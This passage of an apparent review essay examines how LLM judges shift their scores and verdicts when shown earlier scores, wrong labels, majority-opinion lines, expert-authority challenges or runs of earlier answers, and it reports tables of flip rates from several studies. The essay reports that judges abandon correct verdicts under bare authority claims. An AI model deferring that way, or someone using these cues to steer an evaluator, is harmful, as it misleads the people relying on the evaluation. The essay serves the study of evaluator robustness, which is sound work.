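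The model of the two routes predicts this small effect. All four responses to a query were scored with the same example in the prompt, so any shift it caused was shared and could change the winner only through rounding or at the ends of the scale. Rounding matters because the scores are whole numbers. Without an example, 20.4% of queries ended in a tie with one call, and 4.5% did with eight. The example's gain at one call might come from breaking ties that averaging over more calls would break anyway. Lail and Markham offer a similar explanation, that averaging already removes the noise the example would have reduced. They don't report how much the example changed individual scores, so it could have caused a large shared shift while barely changing accuracy.

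*MENLO* (2025), a study of how native-like responses sound in 47 languages, found the same split between scores and preferences. It gave judges three graded examples, from the bottom, middle and top of a five-point scale. The examples improved judges' grades for single responses but only marginally helped them identify the preferred response of two. Showing judges both responses together, without examples, worked better still, by 15.1% on average for preferences.

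Scored examples can substantially change a judge's average score. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 mark 55 scripts, each with five short physics essays, out of 100 in steps of five. Human markers averaged 66.3. The judges averaged 52.4 with no guidance and 53.6 with the humans' marking guidance. When the prompt also included five scripts with their human marks, ranging from the 5th to the 95th percentile, the judges' average rose to 64.0. The standard deviation of their marks fell from 9.8 to 4.3.

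Most of that rise is legitimate. Without the examples, the judges had no way of knowing how generously this department marks, and with them the average error fell for every judge (for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 13.7 marks to 3.0). The narrower spread is harder to assess. It is below the human standard deviation of 6.1, but that figure is for single markers, and the marks on the examples came from averages over five markers, which vary less.

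The examples did not help the judges rank the scripts as the humans did, and rank correlation stayed near zero. Yeadon and colleagues warn that a judge can match the distribution of human marks without telling good work from bad. But the human markers barely agreed with each other either, with an average correlation of 0.054. Even a perfect judge of essays would correlate with the average of five such markers at only about 0.4 to 0.5, so agreement with the human ranking of these scripts is a weak test of a judge.

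### An earlier score for the answer under review

A judge has more reason to rely on an earlier score for the same answer than on an example from elsewhere, because the earlier score appears to measure what the judge has to measure. Kapetanovic and colleagues built their main experiment around such scores. They set 20 tasks, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering, and had GPT-5.2 write one competent but unexceptional answer to each. Eight judges scored the same 20 answers from 0 to 5, with 4.0 as the pass mark.

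Each judge saw each text under three conditions. The baseline prompt contained the task, the answer and the rubric. The revision prompt added a line describing the answer as a revision. The anchored prompt also described it as a revision, and gave an attempt number from 1 to 4 and an earlier score drawn at random between 0 and 3.99. The earlier scores were all below the pass mark because the experiment imitates a workflow in which answers that pass aren't reviewed again. The design required 100 calls at each of four temperatures for every combination of judge, text and condition, or 192,000 judgments in total, of which 185,271 were usable.

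The table compares the anchored prompt with the baseline. The acceptance rate is the share of scores at or above 4.0.

| Judge | Mean shift in score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
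| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to 0.038 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores with the anchored metadata, although the shift was tiny for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B. The intervals come from resampling the 20 texts, so they show how much each result depends on the choice of texts. Claude's interval is wide because the anchor affected some texts far more than others. Neither model size nor general capability predicts the shift. The two largest shifts belong to strong commercial models, and the shifts for the three Llama models don't increase or decrease consistently with model size.

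The mean shift in a judge's scores poorly predicts how many of its decisions change. Gemma-2-9B's scores fell by only 0.07, yet its acceptance rate dropped by 5.7 points, presumably because many of its scores were close to 4.0. Llama-3.2-3B's scores fell more than three times as far, but its acceptance rate dropped by only 3.1 points. The two apparent gains in acceptance are within the margin of error.

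Averaged over the judges, scores fell by 0.338 for factual questions, 0.322 for summaries and 0.282 for creative writing, but only 0.047 for code review. The small drop for code review does not seem to be explained by code giving a judge more to check, since factual answers are also checkable and their scores fell the most. With five texts per task type, the difference could come from the particular texts.

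Kapetanovic and colleagues also considered whether the scores fell only because they started near the top of the scale, with little room to rise. Among the 60 combinations of judge and text with a baseline average between 3.0 and 4.5, scores still fell in 50, by 0.227 on average, so a high starting point can't be the whole explanation.

The prompts in that experiment didn't tell the judge how to use the earlier score, but those in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (Preiss and Yang, 2026) did. Llama-3.1-8B, Falcon3-10B and Llama-3.1-405B reviewed 98 published health papers and scored them from 1 to 4. The prompt said that a specialised model had already scored the paper, and instructed the judge to treat that score as a Bayesian prior and adjust it only if the text gave substantial evidence for doing so.

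In one version, the supplied score was the rounded average of the human reviewers' scores. In every setting, it raised the share of judge scores that matched the humans, from 49.0% to 55.1% in the weakest case and from 63.9% to 84.4% for Llama-3.1-405B. The score was a useful anchor, but the judges gave it too little weight, since copying it would have matched the humans every time.

In the other version, each paper appeared with each of the four possible scores in turn. The judge's final score matched the supplied one in 31.9% of cases, and the two had a correlation of 0.32. Preiss and Yang conclude that the judges don't simply copy the score. A judge that ignored the supplied score and always gave a paper the same mark would match it in 25% of cases, so supplying a score raised exact matches by only about 7 percentage points.

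The review text also changed when the supplied score corrected one that had been too low, putting more emphasis on the paper's strengths. When the supplied score failed to correct the original, the text hardly changed. This is some evidence for the assessment route, although a judge might also raise its score first and then write a kinder review to match.

### Whether the size of the number matters

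If a judge moves part of the way towards an earlier score, an earlier 1.0 should lower its score more than an earlier 3.9. If it reacts only to the presence of an earlier failing score, the two should have the same effect. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 on two texts and got a different result for each.

The first text was a piece of creative writing, selected because it had shown a strong effect. GPT-4.1 gave it 5.00 on average with the baseline prompt, 4.80 when the prompt described it as a revision, and 4.36 with the anchored prompt. Nearly a third of the drop appeared when the prompt described the text as a revision but gave no score or attempt number. The researchers also recorded the probability that GPT-4.1 assigned to each digit when it wrote its score. Without metadata, "5" had a probability of 0.926 and "4" had 0.074. With the anchored metadata, "4" had a probability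 of 1.000 to three decimal places. Changing the earlier score from 1.0 to 3.9 made almost no difference to these probabilities, with slopes of about 0.0002 per point.

Kapetanovic and colleagues describe this as a threshold-like pattern, in which it matters whether the metadata is present but the number hardly matters. However, the flat slopes can't rule out a pull of the size found in the other probe, because the probabilities cover only the digit before the decimal point. The mean of 4.36 shows that GPT-4.1 was writing decimals, so once "4" is certain, a score can move from 4.2 to 4.6 without changing those probabilities.

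That probe is the summary described earlier, for which GPT-4.1's score rose by 0.267 for each extra point in the earlier score. A straight line through those results reaches the unanchored mean at an earlier score of about 4.1, and predicts that an earlier score of 5.0 would raise the judgment about 0.25 above that mean. The study didn't test this prediction, because none of its earlier scores were above 3.99.

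The main experiment drew its earlier scores at random from the whole range, so its data could give the slope for every judge and text, but the published slopes cover only the selected probes. The creative-writing design was also run on three Llama models. Llama-3.2-3B showed a weak version of the GPT-4.1 pattern, and its scores fell by 0.12. The two larger models barely responded to the metadata, so their flat slopes are uninformative because there was almost no effect for the earlier score's value to change.

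The anchored prompt adds an attempt number as well as a score, and the study had no control prompt with an irrelevant number. A judge may reasonably expect a fourth attempt to be worse than a first. Every earlier score was also a failing one, so a general penalty for work that has already failed would produce the same drop as a pull towards a low number. Testing with high earlier scores would separate the two explanations, because a pull would raise the judgment and a penalty for failure would not apply.

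### Earlier labels in a compliance system

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested earlier verdicts given as labels instead of numbers, using 441 marketing messages from an industrial compliance system. Human reviewers had classed each message as compliant, drifting or "shaft" (prohibited content). The system's original classifier, Llama-3-8B, had labelled 219 of the messages correctly and 222 incorrectly. GPT-4.1 then judged all the messages again.

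For the 222 messages the classifier mislabeled, the anchored prompt contained the wrong label. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of them (21.6%) with no metadata, 23.0% when the prompt only called the message a revision, and 25 (11.3%) when it included the label. It repeated the classifier's mistake on 65.8% of the messages with no metadata and 81.5% with the label. Unlike in the creative-writing probe, calling the message a revision made little difference, so the drop in corrections must come from the label or the fields that came with it.

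For each of the 219 correct classifications, the researchers picked one of the two wrong labels at random and presented it as the earlier verdict. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, and it chose the stated wrong label for 41 messages instead of 25. That increase is better evidence of a pull than the 10.2% flip rate given earlier for labels that were correct without the metadata, because rerunning the prompt might also have changed a few of those labels.

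These results show that GPT-4.1 gives weight to an earlier label, but they don't show that this makes the system less accurate overall. Across both groups, GPT-4.1 labelled 48.8% of the messages correctly without metadata, and the original classifier 49.7%. Two judges of similar accuracy should give each other's verdicts considerable weight. In real use, the earlier label would be right for about half of the messages, and would presumably help GPT-4.1 keep some correct labels that it would otherwise have changed. The experiment included only wrong labels, so it measured the harm from this deference but not the benefit.

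### Pairs in which one or both answers carry a score

No published experiment seems to have shown a judge two responses with earlier quality scores attached and then varied the scores. The pointwise results do support some inferences. Suppose the judge moves a fraction w of the way towards the earlier score p on each response. The gap between its assessments becomes

(1 − w)(v_A − v_B) + w(p_A − p_B)

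The first part is the shrinkage described earlier, and the second favours the response with the higher earlier score. If the judge instead subtracts a fixed penalty from any response with a failing score, the gap changes only when just one response has one.

The table shows both rules applied to the earlier example, where A is worth 4.2, B is worth 3.6 and the sensitivity is 2. The 27% pull is the slope from the summary probe with GPT-4.1, and the 0.43 penalty is the average drop in that probe.

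| Earlier scores in the prompt | Gap, 27% pull | P(A preferred) | Gap, fixed penalty | P(A preferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 2.0 on both | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 2.0 on A only | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| 2.0 on A, 3.5 on B | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

A score on only one of the two responses distorts the comparison under both rules. This matters for any system that compares a revised draft with a fresh one and keeps the revised draft's old score in the prompt. If only A carried a score, a penalty as large as Claude-4.5-Sonnet's average drop of 0.71 would make A lose to B. When both responses carry the same score, the preference changes little or not at all, which is consistent with the small effect of shared examples on RewardBench 2. When the scores differ, B's earlier score has to be about 1.6 points higher than A's to reverse a gap of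 0.6 under the 27% pull, while no difference between two failing scores would reverse it under the fixed penalty.

Both rules assume that earlier scores affect the judge's preference by changing how it assesses each response. But if the two scores differ, they also imply a preference for the higher-scored response, and a judge could adopt that preference without reassessing either response. Pointwise experiments can't detect this because the judge sees only one response at a time.

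The closest direct test comes from document search. *InsertRank* (2025) has an LLM rank a list of documents by relevance to a query, with each document's BM25 score shown beside it. BM25 measures how well the words of a document match those of the query. When the documents were already in order of their scores, showing the scores improved the ranking slightly on two benchmarks, from 0.334 to 0.345 on BRIGHT and from 0.480 to 0.484 on R2MED. When the documents were in random order, the scores helped on BRIGHT (0.285 to 0.322) and hurt on R2MED (0.488 to 0.445). Scores attached to competing items can therefore change how an LLM orders them, for better or worse. But BM25 carries real information about relevance, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of an arbitrary quality score.

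There is also reason to distrust predictions about pairs based on pointwise scores. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini gave the two responses to a question nearly the same scores when rating them separately, with average gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 on a ten-point scale. The same judges still picked winners when they saw the responses together, but on many questions with almost no score gap, the winner changed from run to run. For pairs that close, an earlier score on one response might decide the choice, but an experiment would need many repeats of each prompt to distinguish its effect from the judge's ordinary inconsistency.

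## A stated verdict before or after the judge decides

A stated verdict names the response that is supposed to be better, whereas an earlier score describes one response and the judge still has to turn it into a preference. The verdict can come before the judge decides, as a line in the prompt about what most people think, or afterwards, as a reply that disputes the judge's choice. Nearly all the experiments on both kinds use pairs of responses.

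### Majority statements

In an early test, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023, *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*) collected models' answers to 50 questions and had 16 LLM judges compare them two at a time, showing each pair in both orders. They labeled the answers System Star and System Square, and the judge had to reply in the form "System _ is better" without explanation. For the majority test, they added a line after the answers claiming that 85% of people believed one of the systems was better.

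Ten of the 16 judges followed the line in more than 70% of comparisons. Eight judges also saw a version of the line stating that 0% of people preferred the named system. A separate test used an irrelevant line, for example that System Star likes to eat oranges and apples.

| Judge | "85% of people" | "0% of people" | Irrelevant line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ChatGPT | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
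| Cohere | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| InstructGPT | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Baize | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| WizardLM | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Alpaca | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Vicuna | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

ChatGPT and Cohere responded to what the line claimed. They usually chose the system that most people supposedly preferred, never chose the one that supposedly nobody preferred, and mostly ignored the irrelevant line about oranges. Vicuna chose the named system about 80% of the time in all three tests, so naming a system seems to have been enough to sway it, even when the line expressed no opinion about the answers.

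Koo and colleagues expected an unbiased judge to pick the named system about 25% of the time, but that benchmark is questionable. It fits a judge that guesses and is counted only if it picks the named system in both orders. A judge that ignores the line and consistently picks the better answer will pick the named system about half the time, if the researchers chose the name at random. The human participants' share was 47%, which is about what people who ignored the line would produce, though Koo and colleagues read it as a milder form of the bias.

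GPT-4's share of 0.00 is also hard to explain, because a judge that ignored the line would sometimes agree with it by coincidence. Either GPT-4 moved away from the named system, which would be contrast, or the calculation counted something narrower than the paper describes. Three other judges with low shares (Llama 2, the original LLaMA and Koala) gave valid replies to fewer than half of these prompts, so their results are weak evidence of resistance to majorities.

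Ye and colleagues tested six models, including the three judges whose results appeared earlier, and placed the majority line in the judge's instructions. They counted every changed verdict, even if it didn't move towards the named answer. They also tested an irrelevant line, such as one saying that Assistant A loves eating pasta. This is a useful neutral control because it adds text about one response without giving an opinion of it. The table shows their results converted to flip rates.

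| Judge | Same prompt repeated | Irrelevant line | Majority line |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 9.4% | 28.7% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 14.4% | 27.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 21.0% | 20.9% |
| GLM-4 | 11.6% | 18.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude-3.5 | 8.5% | 12.2% | 39.0% |
| Qwen2-72B | 9.6% | 21.5% | 29.0% |

GPT-4o changed its verdict as often after reading an irrelevant line about pasta as after reading that a majority disagreed. ChatGPT's small difference between the two is also uninformative, because the margin of error on each majority figure is about 7 points. Claude-3.5 most clearly responded to the claimed preference itself. It hardly reacted to the irrelevant line but changed 39% of its verdicts after reading that a majority disagreed.

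When Ye and colleagues asked Claude-3.5 to check a judging prompt for bias, it identified the majority line in 92% of cases. GPT-4-Turbo identified it every time.

### Majority statements and newer judges

Newer judges often reason at length before giving a verdict. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested whether this helps, using Qwen 3 4B, a small open-weight model that can run with or without such reasoning. They drew 1,000 items from RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one response is known to be better, and added the claim that 90% of people believed one assistant was better. They also tried an irrelevant passage about an assistant who volunteers at an animal shelter. These are the flip rates:

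| RewardBench subset | Majority, no reasoning | Irrelevant, no reasoning | Majority, with reasoning | Irrelevant, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 7.8% | 5.3% | 6.6% | 4.6% |
| Chat Hard | 20.8% | 15.9% | 15.6% | 10.9% |
| Safety | 9.7% | 6.5% | 6.3% | 6.0% |
| Reasoning | 15.6% | 15.6% | 4.5% | 3.4% |
| Average | 13.5% | 10.8% | 8.2% | 6.2% |

Jayarao and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes judges more robust, but it seems to have made this judge's verdicts steadier in general, with little effect specific to majorities. With reasoning, flip rates fell almost as much for the irrelevant line about an animal shelter as for the majority line. The majority line's flip rate was 2.6 points higher than the irrelevant line's without reasoning and 2.0 points higher with it. The sampling temperature was also slightly lower in the reasoning mode (0.6 against 0.7), which would steady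 the verdicts a little by itself.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* repeated the test of Ye and colleagues with models from 2026. The stated majority always favoured the worse response. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 15 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, compared with 1 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 5 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 6 for Sonnet 5.5. None of the five 2026 judges counted as biased under the paper's margin of 5 in 100. Sonnet 5.5 was slightly over it, but its uncertainty interval runs from 4 to 9.

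This is a real improvement on the judges of 2023, though not a steady one from model to model. GPT-4o, from 2024, changed only 3 in 100, fewer than Sonnet 5.5. That is also well below the excess of about 13 points in the table from Ye and colleagues. The pairs may differ, and Ye and colleagues measured the repeat rate on a larger set of pairs than the majority rate. The measured pull of a majority line therefore depends heavily on how the experimenter set up the comparison.

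Majority claims can also affect which answer a model picks for a factual question. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested nine models on multiple-choice questions with one of four misleading cues, such as a statement that most respondents had chosen option B. Every model fell below 91% accuracy under at least one cue, and the lowest result was 50.5%, for DeepSeek-V3 with a cue that appealed to authority. These accuracies reflect both the cue's influence and the difficulty of the questions. According to the paper, preference-style judging is at least as susceptible to such cues.

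### Challenges after the verdict

A judge can also be shown an opposing verdict after it has given its own. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) tested this on 100 pairs of responses from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini as judges at temperature 0, for 200 initial verdicts. Each judge chose A or B and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. The two responses stayed the same, so only the later conversation could change the result.

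Verdicts rarely changed without pressure. Repeating the original prompt changed 2 of the 200 verdicts. The neutral control, a follow-up that asked the judge to reconsider without favouring either response, changed none.

The challenges came in three kinds. A doubt challenge questioned the verdict without adding evidence. An authority challenge claimed that outside experts disagreed. An evidence challenge gave reasons for preferring a particular response. In the main experiment, every challenge favoured the response the judge had rejected. Dutta and Moharir also ran a second experiment, which they call counterbalanced, in which they assigned the favoured response without regard to the judge's first choice.

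| Follow-up | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|
| Same prompt repeated | 1.0% |
| Neutral request to reconsider | 0.0% |
| Challenge favouring the rejected response, all kinds | 49% |
| The same, authority only | 74% |
| Challenge favouring an independently assigned response, all kinds | 19.4% |
| The same, authority only | 31.7% |

If the second experiment used the three kinds equally often, doubt and evidence together changed about 13% of verdicts, less than half the rate for authority.

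The direction of the changes does not fit the idea that the drop from 49% to 19.4% happened because about half the challenges in the second experiment supported the judge's existing verdict. If those agreeing challenges had no effect, every change would be towards the named response. But judges chose the named response 1.8 percentage points less often after the challenges than after the neutral control. If 19.4 of every 100 verdicts changed and the net movement was −1.8, about 8.8 moved towards the named response and 10.6 moved away from it. Judges had already chosen the named response about 51% of the time, so they abandoned their verdict in about 18% of the cases where the challenge opposed it and about 21% of the cases where the challenge supported it.

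Dutta and Moharir conclude that the judges are easy to unsettle but not easy to steer. This could happen because a message reporting expert disagreement implies that the verdict was wrong, whichever response it names. The judge may then switch to the response it didn't choose before. In the formula for the two routes, this is a push γ whose sign depends on the judge's earlier verdict. The paper describes the challenges without quoting them, so this explanation is a guess.

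The two experiments also give different results for the same situation. When a challenge favours the rejected response, the flip rate is 49% in one experiment and about 18% in the other. Dutta and Moharir do not explain this gap. They lead with the 49% figure, but it is better treated as the upper end of a wide range.

Verdicts also seemed unsettled when a judge faced a sequence of challenges. In 59 cases, a judge received a doubt challenge, then an authority challenge, then an evidence challenge. Its verdict differed from the original in 10.2% of cases after the first, 39.0% after the second and 18.6% after the third, so at least 12 verdicts changed and then changed back. A judge that had reread the responses and found good reason to change its mind would be less likely to change back so quickly, although the reasons in the third challenge may have persuaded it.

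### Confidence and rankings after a challenge

Every verdict in the study had a confidence of at least 70, so a user couldn't have used confidence to find the ones that would later change. Average confidence was 89 before the challenges and 82 after. When an authority challenge reversed a verdict, the judge's confidence fell in 95% of cases, but its confidence in the new choice was still fairly high.

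If the judge's stated confidence were a Bradley–Terry probability, going from 89% for A to 82% for B would change its log-odds by about 3.6. A shift of that size on every pair would reverse any verdict held with 89% confidence, yet only about half the verdicts changed. Either the shift varies a lot between pairs, or stated confidence has little to do with the gap between the responses. The second is more likely, since confidence stayed high even on pairs where the two judges disagreed.

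The effect on a ranking depends on whether the verdict changes go in the same direction. Dutta and Moharir fitted Bradley–Terry rankings before and after the challenges and compared them with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order. When every challenge opposed the first verdict, τ was 0.50. In the second experiment, τ was 1.00 for the six named systems. Almost a fifth of the verdicts had changed, but changes in both directions largely cancelled out. With only six systems, the uncertainty interval is 0.60 to 1.00.

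Dutta and Moharir also propose a single robustness score:

score = 1 − (0.5 × flip rate + 0.5 × net movement towards the named response)

Negative movement counts as zero in the score, which is 0.51 for the first experiment and 0.903 for the second. A judge that reversed every verdict with no net direction would still score 0.5, so the flip rate alone is a better guide for anyone who needs each verdict to stay the same.

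### Bare assertions and reasons

A judge can be right to change its verdict after a challenge. Suppose it prefers A, and the user points out that A's calculation adds two numbers incorrectly. The judge can check this against the response, lower its assessment of A and choose B. The added text changes the verdict by the assessment route and improves the judgment. A message that only claims B is better gives the judge nothing to check in either response.

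A bare assertion can still be evidence, though, if the judge believes that experts really compared the responses. The earlier formula for a reference that conflicts with the judge's own answer applies here too. Dutta and Moharir's judges agreed with human preferences on about 67% of the pairs with human labels. If the experts were right 90% of the time and made independent errors, the odds would favour them over the judge by about 4.4 to 1 when the two disagreed. A judge that accepted the claim at face value should therefore switch in nearly every case. It would switch by the direct route, because the experts' opinion bears on the verdict without revealing anything new about the answers.

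The claim arrived in a chat message with nothing to support it, and the results suggest that the judges weren't weighing it as evidence. A judge that had reassessed the responses should give up its wrong verdicts much more readily than its right ones. When their first verdict was challenged, judges reversed 54% of the verdicts that disagreed with the human label and 45% of those that agreed. Because most first verdicts agreed with the humans, 64% of the reversals moved away from the human label. With authority challenges, agreement with the human labels fell from 67% to 48%. The wrong verdicts were probably also on pairs closer in quality, which could explain the nine-point difference without any reassessment.

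The evidence challenges argued for whichever response the experiment had assigned, even the worse one, so they don't settle whether reasons work differently. A judge that responded to the quality of an argument should switch more often when the argument is sound. In the second experiment, authority challenges lowered agreement with human preferences by about 3 points, while evidence challenges did not lower it. This slightly suggests that reasons did less harm than claims of authority.

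*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) has a better set of challenges for telling reasons from assertions. It disputes a model's own answer to a question instead of a verdict on a pair, but the same design would work for verdicts. One challenge gives another model's complete reasoning, a second cuts that reasoning short, and a third gives only the final answer. Others are casual remarks, such as "Are you sure?", or a brief comment on the first point where the two arguments differ.

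Each of these steps adds one thing when applied to a judge. "Are you sure?" doesn't name a response, so any change it causes beyond a neutral control comes from the judge being doubted. The bare answer adds a named response, and the full reasoning adds something the judge can check. If the flip rate is barely higher with the full reasoning than with the bare answer, the reasons have added little. It would also help to give the judge the same opposing argument at the start, next to an argument for the other response. If the judge rejects the argument there but accepts it as a follow-up, it is responding to being challenged rather than to the argument's content.

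### Close pairs and the neutral control

A fixed push should flip close pairs more often than lopsided ones, and the data are consistent with this. Dutta and Moharir's two judges initially disagreed on 17 pairs, which were probably close, and agreed on 83. Challenging the initial verdicts reversed 75% of them on the pairs where the judges had disagreed and 43% where they had agreed. The majority line had its largest effect in the hardest RewardBench subset, Chat Hard, where Qwen 3 4B without reasoning flipped 20.8% of its verdicts, compared with 7.8% on the ordinary chat pairs.

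This pattern doesn't identify the route, because a change in the assessments would also tip close pairs first. It is evidence against a judge that simply copies the stated verdict and ignores the responses, since such a judge would flip at the same rate on close and lopsided pairs. But 43% is a high rate for pairs on which both judges had agreed, so if the stated verdict adds a push while leaving the assessments intact, that push would have to be strong. Seventeen pairs are too few for the plot of verdicts against quality gaps described earlier.

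When a line in the prompt states a majority opinion, much of its effect comes from the presence of an extra sentence. An irrelevant sentence also changes many verdicts, and it accounts for all of the changes for GPT-4o in the CALM test and most of them for Qwen 3 4B. Much of the reported deference to majorities is therefore sensitivity to any sentence about one of the responses. By contrast, after the judge has given a verdict, a neutral request to reconsider changes nothing, so the reversals that follow a challenge must come from what the challenge adds.

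The zero is partly an effect of the setup. At temperature 0, a judge that leans only 55% towards A will choose A every time, so repetition doesn't show that the pair is clear-cut. A small push could reverse such a verdict even if the neutral control showed no changes. The judge also sees its first verdict when it reconsiders, which may make it more likely to repeat that verdict than if it were deciding afresh. A challenge would then have to overcome that pull as well as the judge's view of the responses.

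The most direct test of the routes would have the judge score both responses before and after it sees the stated verdict. Neither Dutta and Moharir nor the majority studies ran this test. After a challenge, the second scores would need to come from a separate prompt that contains the challenge but not the judge's new verdict, because a judge that has just chosen B may adjust its scores to match that choice.

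## Earlier items judged in the same conversation

A judge's context can include scores and verdicts on other items, because many evaluation pipelines send a long run of items through one prompt or conversation. A careful judge would have little reason to let those scores and verdicts influence its decision. In contrast, a majority line or an expert's objection concerns the pair under review, and the earlier score that Kapetanovic and colleagues showed judges was for the same answer.

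### Why many items share one context

A judge needs the same instructions for every item, so a developer who starts a new prompt for each item pays to process those instructions every time. Putting many items in one prompt and asking for all the verdicts together costs less, as does giving the judge items one after another in a single conversation. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, cite a study of social-science annotation in which batches of 25 to 100 items cut token costs by more than 80% and accuracy by less than 2 points.

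When a judge writes its twelfth verdict in a batch of 25, it has already read the other 24 items and its own eleven earlier verdicts. In a conversation, the only other items it has read are the earlier ones, each followed by the judge's verdict on it. Some systems also retrieve past decisions from a database, so the judge sees earlier items with verdicts that someone else recorded.

Xie and Alanwar had five open-weight models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judge 2,000 single items in each of three tasks. Shuffling the items into new random batches of 25 changed 11% to 22% of the decisions on harmful comments and short student answers, 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points more than renaming the item labels or rewording the instruction did. Agreement with human labels barely changed, so a developer who checks only accuracy would not notice the shifts. Four models with 14 to 32 billion parameters changed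 6% to 15% of their decisions. On star ratings for reviews, where the right answer is usually obvious, the five smaller models changed only 2.9% to 3.9%.

One student wrote that an organism's "optimum condition is in his range of tolerance", and human graders marked the answer correct. Qwen3-4B also marked it correct, with a probability of 0.97, when it graded the answer alone. In two random batches the model marked it partly correct, with probabilities of 1.00 and 0.85, and in a third it marked the answer correct.

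Small influences can change this many decisions because each decision depends on which side of a threshold an item's score falls. Xie and Alanwar show that the flip rate grows roughly with the square root of the variance that the context adds to the judge's underlying scores. If half the items pass, context that accounts for 1% of the variance flips 4.5% of decisions, and context that accounts for 10% flips 14.4%.

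They also edited single outputs partway through to see what causes the effect. Replacing the judge's earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7% to 23% of decisions, and replacing the texts of the neighbouring items changed 9% to 26%. Because the batches were random, the changes went in both directions. We need experiments that choose the earlier items deliberately to see which way each one shifts the judge's decisions.

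### A history of mostly "yes" or mostly "no"

Temkit (2026), in *AMEL* (accumulated message effects on LLM judgments), tested whether a judge that has just said "no" ten times still judges the eleventh item fairly. In three yes/no tasks, the judge decides whether a piece of code is ready for production, whether a forum comment is appropriate, or whether a meal is a healthy choice. Each task has 21 test items, seven clearly good, seven clearly bad and seven borderline. Each judgment is of a single item.

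The judge saw each item in a clean context or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions with answers. The earlier answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. They were correct, so a history of mostly "no" answers contained mostly insecure code, abusive comments or unhealthy meals. The experiment used twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and the open-weight Llama and Qwen families, with ten runs per prompt and 84,088 calls in all.

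Temkit's bias score is the share of answers that match the history's dominant answer, minus the same share in the clean context. A positive score means the judge moved towards its earlier verdicts. Evenly split histories have no dominant answer, so the score uses the share of "no" answers instead. The average score was −0.054, a shift of about five percentage points. Cohen's d, here the average score divided by its standard deviation, was −0.17 (interval −0.21 to −0.13). The judge's most common answer changed in 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history, with rates of 29.3% for code, 10.9% for comments and 6.4% for meals. Temkit doesn't report how often the most common answer changed between two clean runs, but repeated answers in the clean context agreed with each other 96.9% of the time, so chance can't explain much of the change.

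The direction of the shift is less clear. The abstract and several later passages describe a pull towards "no", but the definition of the score implies the opposite, as the table shows.

| Earlier answers | Average bias score | Implied change in the share of "no" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.113 | −11.3 points |
| Evenly split | −0.101 | −10.1 points |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | −5.3 points |

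By the definition, every kind of history made the judges say "no" less often. The study's other measurements are consistent with this. In a clean context, GPT-4.1 Nano gave "yes" a probability of 0.13 on the code questions, and both kinds of history raised it. For the five comments that Temkit lists as the most extreme cases, the answer was "no" in all ten clean runs and "yes" in all ten runs after ten mostly negative turns. One of these comments was "This is the dumbest idea I've ever heard. Who approved this?" A rude complaint like this may look mild after comments that include hate speech and threats.

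This effect is at least partly contrast. The judges said "no" about 6 points less often after a run of "no" answers than after a run of "yes" answers, the reverse of what they would do if they were copying their own verdicts. They also drifted towards "yes" regardless of the mix of earlier answers. Temkit reports that judgments shift towards the history when it agrees with the item's correct answer (+0.055) and away from it when it doesn't (−0.116). A general drift towards "yes" would produce the same split, because two thirds of the test items have "yes" as their coded answer and judgments of the clearly bad items hardly moved.

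The mostly negative history had the larger effect. In Temkit's item-by-item comparison, the shift averaged 0.169 in size after mostly "no" and 0.111 after mostly "yes", a ratio of 1.52. These figures ignore the direction of the shift, so they don't show whether a negative history makes the judge harsher.

The shift was largest on items where the model had been unsure. When its ten clean answers were close to evenly split, d was −0.36, compared with −0.15 when they were unanimous. As with close pairs, the largest errors fall on borderline cases, where a consistent judge is most needed. But 6,203 of the 7,079 cases in this analysis were unanimous, so the unanimous cases still account for most of the total shift.

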